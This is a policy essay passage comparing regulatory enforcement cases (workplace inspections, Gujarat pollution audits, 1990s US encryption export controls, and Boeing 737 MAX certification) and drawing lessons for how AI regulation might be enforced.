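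*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) notes that OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. These results therefore show that a regulator with very low enforcement capacity can still make the workplaces it inspects safer, but not that it makes workplaces much safer overall. If inspectors visit 1% of workplaces in a year and cut injuries there by 9%, their visits directly reduce the national total by less than 0.1%, or somewhat more if they choose dangerous workplaces. Any further reduction has to come from firms that improve safety because they might be inspected, and Levine acknowledged that the California study could not measure this effect.

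*Regulation enforcement*, a study of American mines from 2004 to 2009, tried to measure the effect of the threat of enforcement. When the government raised penalties but inspected as often as before, mines became no safer. When it then inspected more often at the higher penalties, accidents fell significantly. The mines did not respond to fines as the simplest economic models predict, so a government that raises fines to save money on inspectors may not improve safety.

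Better targeting may also help the same staff prevent more injuries. OSHA mostly sends inspectors to workplaces with bad injury records. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many with the same number of inspections. They estimated that inspecting the workplaces where the algorithm expected the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. These estimates come from past data, and firms might behave differently once they knew how OSHA chose which workplaces to inspect.

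### Who pays the auditor

Many regulators rely on private auditors as well as their own inspectors. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit of their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors. On paper the state could disqualify auditors who cheated, and no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

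*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system produced largely fictitious reports. Plants paid about $480 for an audit that cost roughly $800 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. For particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but when independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings were over it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking too good.

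The researchers worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old arrangement. For the others, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
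4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned more, up to about $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate earned about $700.

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as compliant under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

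The new system also reduced pollution. Six months after the last audit, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest fifth of plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. This explains why the reduction was concentrated in the dirtiest plants, since honest reports exposed few others to these threats.

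The researchers estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but they called these numbers far from definitive. The pollution result also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, although auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Two years may also be too short for plants to learn how to corrupt the engineers who do the backchecks.

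Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audit scheme as futile because the regulator did not follow up on the audits. This was largely true, since the regulator believed the reports were worthless and gave them only a formal review. The court refused. Scrapping the scheme would have abolished a rule that was failing because of who paid the auditors, which a modest reform could change. According to the International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, the regulator later issued new guidelines based on the findings.

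### Twice as many inspections, little less pollution

At the same time, the team tested whether more government inspections would help. The sample was 960 plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the project. The regulator continued as usual with 479 of them. The other 481 received extra inspections, at least one a year and about three on average, which more than doubled the number of visits. The researchers assigned the extra visits at random, so inspectors could not choose where they went.

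*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that plants complied only slightly more often when they were inspected more. Some plants that would have been just over the limit moved to just under it. The extra inspections found many more plants with moderate violations, but no more with the extreme violations that the regulator punishes.

This happened because the inspectors already knew roughly where to look. Half of the plants received less than one ordinary inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Random visits usually went to plants in no danger of a serious penalty, so their owners had no reason to change anything. Using a statistical model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.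 That figure depends on the model, because they did not run a trial in which the regulator chose where the extra visits went.

Random inspections seem to have worked much better in California than in Gujarat, for at least two possible reasons. Cal/OSHA drew its names only from dangerous industries, so even its random visits were partly targeted. The violations were also different. Nearly all the Gujarat plants had installed the legally required pollution equipment, and it worked well, but many did not run it. A plant can switch off a filter as soon as the inspector leaves, whereas an employer who puts a guard on a machine after an inspection will probably leave it there.

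The regulator's information was still poor. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' article in Microeconomic Insights, points out that an agency cannot learn a plant's yearly emissions from a couple of half-hour visits. They suggest sensors that continuously send readings to the regulator, and milder but more certain penalties. Using these sensors for enforcement might require a change in the law, because India wrote its pollution limits for hand-collected samples, and the regulator may be unable to punish a plant based on sensor readings.

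In one Gujarat experiment, doubling inspections achieved little. In the other, with the same regulator and many of the same plants, changing the auditors' incentives had a much larger effect on what the regulator knew and a clearer effect on pollution. A government that had seen only the first experiment might have concluded that enforcement was futile. When more enforcement of the existing kind fails to make a weakly enforced AI rule work, that is a reason to ask what the inspectors are missing before repealing the rule.

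### Why firms obey when nobody is looking

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington took up what is now called the Harrington paradox. As *The Harrington Paradox Squared* describes it, firms seemed to comply with environmental rules at high rates, although inspections were infrequent and fines were rare and small. If firms only compared the expected penalty with the cost of complying, most would be expected to break the rules.

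Harrington answered that a violation can cost a firm more than the fine, because it brings closer scrutiny in later years. Suppose a firm can comply for $10,000 a year. While in good standing, it has a 20% chance of inspection, and the only penalty for a violation is a place on a watch list. Firms on the list have a 50% chance of inspection and pay $16,000 if the inspector finds a violation. They leave the list when an inspector finds them compliant.

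The expected fine on the list is $8,000 and complying costs $2,000 more, so a firm that thought only about the current year would never comply. But complying also gives a firm on the list an even chance of returning to good standing. If the firm values each year's costs at 90% of the previous year's, that chance is worth about $6,000, so it complies until it is off the list and then goes back to violating. In the long run it complies two years in seven and never pays a fine. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly and fined every violation it found, the expected fine would be about $4,600 a year and the firm would never comply.

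A watch list of this kind gets a regulator some compliance where it would otherwise get none, but two years in seven is not a high rate. The mechanism also relies on firms calculating fairly carefully. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had people play firms moving between two such groups. The players responded to the incentives less sharply than the model predicts, as one would expect of people who make mistakes.

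Habit may be another part of the answer. Gupta and Araral ran an inspection game with 164 people in India, Singapore and Kazakhstan. The players acting as firms complied far more than a calculating firm would, even though in over 60% of rounds those acting as regulators chose a cheap audit that detects little. The best predictor of a player's compliance was whether that player was already complying. Thorough inspections increased compliance, but the effect wore off in about three rounds. If real firms behave similarly, a regulator can rely on good habits for a while, but not indefinitely. Lukyanov's capacity trap, in which firms take a run of missed audits as a sign that the regulator is weak, is one way such habits could end.

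Firms may also comply less than the puzzle implies. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that over eight years 60% to 75% of nearly 7,000 major American facilities with water pollution permits said they were breaking federal law. Some penalties can also be severe even when the average is low. In the year before the auditor experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten, so an owner far over the limit had good reason to worry even if most violators escaped punishment. *Environmental enforcement and compliance*, a survey of research on pollution, safety and tax, concludes that inspections and penalties deter violations but cannot fully explain firms' behaviour.

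The puzzle weakens the argument for doing less, because a low detection rate alone doesn't show that firms are ignoring a rule. But high compliance doesn't prove that a rule works, because firms may be doing what they would have done without it, or obeying only the part that an inspector can see, as the Gujarat plants did when they bought filters and left them off. Finding out what a rule achieves requires comparing firms that face it, or face more enforcement of it, with similar firms that don't.

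### Why AI may be different

The regulators in these studies knew what a violation was. A safety inspector can see that a machine has no guard, and a technician in Gujarat could compare a chimney sample with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. There is no comparable measure of how dangerous a frontier model is, so an inspector with full access could examine a dangerous model and not recognise it. If a model fails to break into a test network, the evaluators may have shown that it is safe, or they may have given it the wrong instructions or too little time.

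Backchecks worked in Gujarat because two competent teams that sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings. An AI regulator could have a second team repeat an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model. This would probably catch anyone who had skipped the tests or invented the results, but not a danger that neither team knew how to test for. Both teams would then report that the model was safe, and a bonus for agreeing would reward them for the mistake.

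Improvements from AI inspections may also be shorter-lived than the safety gains in California, which persisted for at least five years. A developer may replace or modify a frontier model within months, and a clean result for the old version is weak evidence about the new one. Inspected firms may also prepare for the inspection. The Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day. A developer could likewise submit a model with stronger safeguards than the one its customers later use.

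Targeting depends on past records. OSHA had injury data from thousands of workplaces, and Gujarat's inspectors had years of experience with the plants, but no regulator has records of past AI catastrophes to help predict one. A regulator could, however, inspect every frontier developer, and would only have to choose which models and hazards to examine. Clinics, banks and employers that use AI are much more like the workplaces in the American studies, so the findings on targeting should apply to them fairly well.

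The Gujarat reforms also needed a regulator with enforcement powers and a supply of auditors. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because the state could cut off their electricity. An honest report on an open-weight model would achieve much less if it arrived after release. The researchers could assign auditors at random because dozens of certified firms wanted the work and engineering colleges could check their results. Far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them need the developer's permission to do it. The effect of the US bills that would require independent auditors for AI developers therefore depends on details such as who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who can repeat the tests.

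Field experiments are unlikely to settle how well such rules work for frontier developers. The federal safety study covered more than 13,000 workplaces, and its 4% reduction in injuries was still not quite statistically significant. An experiment that randomized a handful of companies could not detect an effect of that size on harms that may never have happened before.

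## US export controls on encryption, relaxed in 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies were its main users for most of its history, and the United States kept it on the Munitions List, so a company needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. By the 1990s banks, software companies and private citizens wanted it too, and much of it was software that anyone could copy. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the controls, largely because it could not make them work without unacceptable drawbacks.

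### Why encryption counted as a weapon

American intelligence agencies intercept foreign communications, and strong encryption can make the intercepts unreadable. In a statement reproduced in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a State Department official warned that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their plans, as foreign armed forces already did.

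The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives a detailed account of the policy. The council advises the government on science, and 13 of the 16 members of its committee were cleared to see classified evidence. The committee concluded that the government used the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption and to learn what companies were building, since exporters had to submit their products for approval. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would be able to read fewer communications in the long run.

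The main limit was on key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, companies could export mass-market products with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities, as ordinary commercial goods. The keys that two computers use to agree on a message key could have up to 512 bits. To check a product, the State Department sent the company data and a key, then compared the encrypted result with the right answer. Banks could buy stronger products, and no law limited what Americans used within the United States.

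The 40-bit limit was a bright-line rule of the kind that Glaeser and Shleifer expect to work well, since officials could easily measure compliance. But the committee found no analytical basis for the figure and thought it was probably a political compromise. The limit also went out of date quickly. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a 40-bit message in eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one $83,000 computer. At that machine's speed, trying every 40-bit key would take 15 days, and every 56-bit key about 2,700 years.

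The Clinton administration hoped to resolve the conflict through *key escrow*, in which a third party keeps a copy of each key and releases it to officials who have legal authority. The Clipper chip, which it announced in 1993, would have encrypted telephone calls strongly while government agencies held the keys. In 1995 the administration proposed easier exports for software with keys of up to 64 bits if the keys were in escrow.

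Companies and users resisted key escrow. A National Research Council committee observed that even a ban on encryption without escrow would be largely unenforceable, because people could encrypt a message with other software before passing it to an approved device. Key escrow therefore gave police the least access to the people they most wanted to overhear. According to Tech Monitor, the committee opposed promoting escrow aggressively but supported pilot projects.

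### The pressures on the policy

Critics of the controls pointed to foreign competition. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. That count overstates what was available, because the survey relied mostly on brochures. When the survey covered about 800 products, the company had obtained fewer than a tenth of them. The National Research Council committee examined some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious weaknesses. One British product, for example, accepted a single-character key. But the committee doubted that comparable American products were any better. A government study found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. In 1996 foreign competition was still mostly a threat, but foreign companies had the skill to supply the products if American ones could not.

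The controls also covered the publication of computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials replied that he needed an export licence for the program, his academic paper about it and his instructions in English. Bernstein sued in 1995. During the case, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. The new rules exempted code printed on paper, which a reader abroad could type into a computer, but covered the same code on a floppy disk.

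In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein. It held that source code written by cryptographers is a form of speech and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained its publication. The rules gave officials unlimited discretion, set no deadline for applications that reached the President, and did not allow courts to review the final decision.

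The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts that the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first, and Bernstein lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue. The courts therefore did not strike down the controls. But the case may well have influenced the outcome, since the White House announced its new policy four months after the panel's decision, and the new rules freed the kind of code Bernstein wanted to publish.

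Industry complained most about lost sales. One trade association cited known losses of $160 million in 1993, while another said that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. The National Research Council committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A foreign customer might have rejected an American product because of its encryption or its price, and there was no record of customers who never called.

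The harm to security inside the United States was easier to see. Companies disliked selling two versions of a product, so many gave Americans the weak one as well. Netscape sold a strong version of its web browser in shops, but far more Americans used the weaker version they could download. Microsoft shipped a version of its Windows NT operating system worldwide with 40-bit encryption as standard. Licensing was also slow. One company was still waiting after more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, though officials had told it approval would be a formality.

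The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. It wanted the government to make it easy to export products using the Data Encryption Standard, which has 56-bit keys, and to raise the limit as computers improved. Exporters would give the government full technical details in confidence. The committee's experts misjudged how long the 56-bit limit would last. They thought 56 bits would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

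### What changed in January 2000

In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, had already agreed to lift export limits on mass-market encryption products with keys of up to 64 bits. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) presented the American rules as partly carrying out that agreement, but those rules went much further. The bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) set the following duties for the main kinds of export.

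| Export | Main duty after January 2000 |
|---|---|
| Products with keys of any length, to foreign companies and individuals | A technical review before sale and, for some products, reports afterwards |
| Widely available retail products, to any buyer, including governments | A technical review before sale |
| Public source code that developers can use without paying a fee | Notice to the bureau of the web address, or a copy of the code, with no review |
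| Other products, to foreign governments | A licence |
| Products for Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | The existing restrictions |

An exporter could usually start selling to non-government customers 30 days after submitting a complete request for review, unless officials objected. The bureau said the review was meant to classify products, "not to delay or deny" sales. The government had largely stopped trying to slow the spread of encryption, but it could still learn from the reviews what companies were selling.

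Officials acknowledged the limits of their control more openly in the rules on source code. Under those rules, posting code on a public website did not in itself count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country, even though people there could download it.

Whether this was less regulation depends on the measure. Companies could now sell strong products almost everywhere, but the bureau expected the time they spent on one set of encryption paperwork to fall only from 703 hours a year to 692. In January 2000, the bureau promised to protect American exporters if the European Union freed its own encryption trade. That October, another rule titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the 30-day wait for exports to the EU and eight other countries.

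### Were the controls futile?

The controls did make a difference in the mid-1990s. The National Research Council committee concluded that they had significantly slowed the worldwide use of encryption. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign companies sold popular software with encryption built in. Free encryption programs were available online, but most people use whatever comes with the software they already have, so restricting a few large companies affected millions of users.

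It is hard to say how large the delay was. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally use any kind, so some of the low use abroad must have come from lack of interest. The controls also failed against many of the most important targets. Major powers designed their own codes, and hostile states could use pirated American software because they had little reason to respect copyright or export terms. American companies also had legal ways around the rules. They could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would then add it. RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund the development of new encryption software by that government's scientists.

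The controls therefore worked best on people who did not care much about secrecy, which still had some value because careless targets can reveal useful information. The stronger case against the controls in 1996 was that they were inefficient and would become futile. As encryption spread, intelligence agencies stood to gain less from them each year. Meanwhile, businesses and private citizens were moving their money and records online, so weak protection put more of these at risk.

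The security gains after 2000 are hard to measure, because no similar country kept the old American rules and the growth of online shopping would have encouraged encryption anyway. The most direct gain was that companies could sell one strong version of their products everywhere. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, surveyed the internet in 2015 and found 14.3 million servers offering encrypted web connections with certificates that browsers trusted. Modern browsers no longer asked for the weak "export" encryption of the 1990s, but many servers still offered it, which turned out to be dangerous.

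### The weakness that outlived the rule

Programmers had complied with the controls by building two grades of encryption into the protocols that protect web traffic. A browser and a server agreed on a grade at the start of each connection. The export grade used 512-bit keys for the initial exchange, and operators left it on after 2000 so that old software would keep working. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that exploited the export grade.

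1. The attacker gets between a browser and a server, for example by controlling the network that connects them.
2. The browser asks for strong encryption, and the attacker changes the request to ask for the export grade.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker, who has already broken that key, can read the traffic and alter it.

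Breaking an export key took several hours and cost about $100, and many servers kept the same key until they were restarted. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that researchers broke the key of the National Security Agency's website and could insert their own content into the site. According to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), 36.7% of web servers with trusted certificates still supported this type of export key on the day the attack was disclosed.

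A second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. After a week of initial computation, Adrian and colleagues could break each new connection in about a minute. Of the million most popular websites they examined, 8.4% were vulnerable. A third attack, described in *DROWN*, used export ciphers in a 1995 protocol to decrypt modern connections for $440 each. It threatened 33% of all servers offering encrypted web connections.

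These figures measure how many servers were exposed, not how many people were attacked. Virus Bulletin thought FREAK suited spies better than ordinary criminals, because the attacker must be able to intercept the connection. The controls were only part of the cause. *A Messy State of the Union*, the paper behind FREAK, traced such flaws to programming errors that had gone unnoticed for years, and server operators could have switched off the old ciphers at any time since 2000. But without the controls, there would have been no export-grade encryption to exploit.

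The episode revealed a harm that nobody had counted when estimating lost sales in the 1990s. The controls were supposed to protect American intelligence gathering, and the later damage was to everyone's security, so this was not quite a backfire. It does show that repeal alone may not end the harm from a bad rule. Within a week of the disclosure, the share of trusted servers supporting the FREAK keys had fallen from 36.7% to 6.5%, so a clean-up had been possible all along. A government that repeals a technical requirement should also check what companies built to satisfy it. The risk is greatest when a rule makes companies weaken a product. An obsolete safety test for AI would waste money, but it would not leave a vulnerability in the model.

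### When the same reasoning applies

Encryption software was very hard to control because it was easy to copy. A disk with an encryption program on it looks like any other disk, so illegal exports were harder to detect, and one copy abroad could be copied any number of times, so they were nearly impossible to reverse. The committee found that the controls had been reasonably effective for encryption hardware, which officials could track much as they tracked other munitions. Open-weight models are similarly easy to copy, but a model that stays on its developer's computers is not, and neither are the chips used to train it.

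Foreign supply mattered because a control on American companies could achieve little once customers had a good alternative. Counting foreign products is a poor way to tell whether they had one, as the survey of brochures showed. For an AI rule, it is more useful to compare the restricted model with the best substitute people would actually use, including how far behind the substitute is.

Encryption also had large defensive benefits. It protects the trade secrets, bank transfers and power grids that police and security agencies also try to defend, and the committee concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Criminals can use encryption to hide their plans but not to carry them out. An AI system that finds software flaws, by contrast, can help an attacker as directly as a defender, so its wider release would not necessarily improve security.

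The harm from relaxing the controls was also likely to be gradual. Intelligence agencies would lose access to some messages, but they could develop other methods. The committee wanted to keep some controls to "buy time" for them to adjust. When the danger is a single catastrophe, a delay of even a year or two may justify major sacrifices if defenders use it to prepare.

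## Boeing's 737 MAX and safety certification delegated to the manufacturer

The United States relaxed its encryption controls mainly because officials could not stop software from spreading. In aviation, the government delegated much of its safety checking to manufacturers because their engineers understood the aircraft better than officials did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every airliner built in the country, lets employees of companies such as Boeing do much of the approval work on its behalf. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under this system. Two of the planes crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people.

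The reasoning behind delegation resembles the argument for regulating AI less. As a product becomes more complex, the firm's knowledge advantage over the regulator grows, and officials find less in each hour of review. On this reasoning, the regulator should leave more decisions to the firm and save its own experts for the riskiest ones.

### How delegation works

An airliner needs a *type certificate*, which approves its design. Each aircraft that leaves the factory then needs an *airworthiness certificate*, which confirms that it is safe to fly. A design goes through the following steps.

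1. The manufacturer proposes the design, and the FAA decides whether to treat it as new or as an amendment to an approved one. For an amendment, it reviews only the changes and whatever they affect.
2. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on a certification plan. The FAA decides which parts to keep for its own engineers and which to delegate, and it can change its mind later.
3. The manufacturer does the tests and analyses. On the delegated parts, some of its employees, called *authorised representatives*, judge on the FAA's behalf whether the results meet the regulations.
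4. The FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the certificate if the design complies.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the most detailed account of how delegation worked at Boeing. The FAA used to appoint the engineers who represented it, and they dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme created in 2005, an approved company can appoint and manage these representatives itself. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and they communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers, partly to reduce the number of questions the agency had to answer. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, so there were more than 60 representatives for each FAA engineer.

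The FAA intended the programme for well-understood or low-risk designs, so that its own staff could concentrate on new and safety-critical ones. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

### The case for relying on the manufacturer

In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, estimated that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do the delegated work itself, according to the Associated Press' *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019). Elwell was defending the programme, but even if his estimate is right, the cost would be about $1.80 for each of the roughly one billion passengers who fly in the United States every year. Finding 10,000 people with the right expertise would have been a bigger obstacle than the money, since many of those who know a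 new aircraft well work for the company that designed it.

Delegation also saves time. In written testimony printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The State of Airline Safety* (2023), Elwell explained that it gives manufacturers more flexibility and more control over their schedules. The FAA still took part directly in certifying the MAX. Its pilots and engineers participated in 133 of the 297 certification flight tests, and Burleson (2019), testifying for the agency, said its staff spent 110,000 hours on the aircraft. That equals about 11 people working full time for the five years that certification took.

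The safety record is the best evidence for delegation. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by experts the transportation secretary appointed after the crashes, reports that deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. The comparison is skewed in delegation's favor, because 1996 was an unusually deadly year and the 2019 figure excludes both MAX crashes, which happened that fiscal year but on foreign airlines. Better training and technology also helped reduce deaths. Still, American airlines had only one passenger death in more than 90 million flights over the decade before the hearing, which would be surprising if delegation were generally dangerous.

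### What Boeing's staff knew about MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the angle was normal.

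Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to avoid delays and expensive pilot training. The table shows the House committee's findings on the flow of information.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and finds the result "catastrophic" | Federal guidance assumes a response within 4 seconds; the committee found no evidence that the four representatives who knew of the test told the agency |
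| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training | The committee found no evidence that the representative who agreed to the plan told the agency |
| 2015–16 | Representatives ask about failures of a single sensor and about MCAS activating repeatedly | The concerns raised in 2016 do not reach the agency |
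| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful version of MCAS, and hours later the company asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Officials agree to the removal without knowing about the redesign |

The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual. Boeing also was not required to report the 2012 simulator result. But in a later settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

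Meanwhile, the FAA increased the share of certification tasks it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The Special Committee counted differently and put the initial share at 35 of 93. The FAA initially kept MCAS for its own engineers and delegated it to Boeing only after several years of review.

Some mistakes might have happened even without delegation. The FAA's rules did not require tests that combined a mechanical failure with a human error, and its inspectors shared Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a faulty MCAS as a familiar problem that had a standard checklist. But an international review commissioned by the FAA concluded that the agency's technical staff would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it is plausible because Boeing's own representatives had asked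 about the flaws that later proved fatal.

### Two crashes and a late correction

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. When another crew flew the same aircraft the next day, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157.

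The FAA had the power to ground every MAX in the United States, but this was of little use while officials underestimated how serious the problem was. Nine days after the first crash, the agency instead ordered airlines to revise their flight manuals to remind pilots how to respond to unexpected movements of the stabiliser. Boeing submitted a software fix in January, and the FAA was still testing it when the second aircraft crashed. Even then, the agency thought its data did not justify a grounding. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when new evidence showed similarities between the two flights. By then, China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

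Another failure was a more ordinary breach of the rules. The MAX's approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing knew this and kept delivering them, and a representative who also knew did not tell the FAA. Delegation had therefore weakened the FAA's ability to detect problems, since the agency missed both a dangerous design and a departure from the design it had approved.

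### What the investigations concluded

The official investigations agree on many of the facts but disagree about delegation. The U.S. Department of Transportation's Special Committee found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process and that the process was effective. Experts told the committee that treating the MAX as an entirely new design would not have made it safer. The committee recommended better analysis of how pilots respond to failures but warned against dismantling delegation, because doing so might lose the expertise behind the safety record. Its job was to review the system without assigning blame, so its finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process is weak evidence of whether anyone withheld information.

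The House committee considered it damning that an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice. It blamed excessive delegation and regulatory capture. Its evidence included a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". Boeing paid and supervised them, and it gave the MAX's chief engineer stock options as a reward for keeping to the schedule. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

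Penalties were too small to offset these incentives. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Even the full $36 million would have been less than 0.05% of the company's gross profits over the previous few years. The risk of losing customers and being sued after a crash gave Boeing a much stronger reason to care about safety. But that risk was remote and uncertain, while the pressure to meet the schedule was immediate. The manager of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in the conference room.

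The Department of Transportation's inspector general took a position between the two committees, finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing's arrangements did not make the representatives independent enough. This is the most convincing of the three accounts, because it explains how a process could work for decades and then fail. The FAA relied on Boeing to point out what was new and dangerous, and with MCAS Boeing had a financial reason not to.

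### Closer supervision and the return of authority

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can take over important flight controls without a pilot's command. It also required the FAA to approve individual representatives and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with their work. Two months later, the inspector general warned that much remained to be done (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two remain open, including one to update the rule that lets manufacturers amend the certificates of old designs.

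The FAA had also taken over the final check of each new aircraft. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a nearly new MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. Putting government inspectors in charge of the final check was not enough to catch the defect, which is hidden behind the cabin wall by that stage.

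The FAA responded by limiting production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month. A later inspector general's audit found weaknesses in how the agency identifies and resolves Boeing's production problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA had gradually raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026.

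The FAA returned the final check to Boeing in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. According to the FAA (2026), Boeing regained the authority for all MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026, after eight months of data showed comparable results whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

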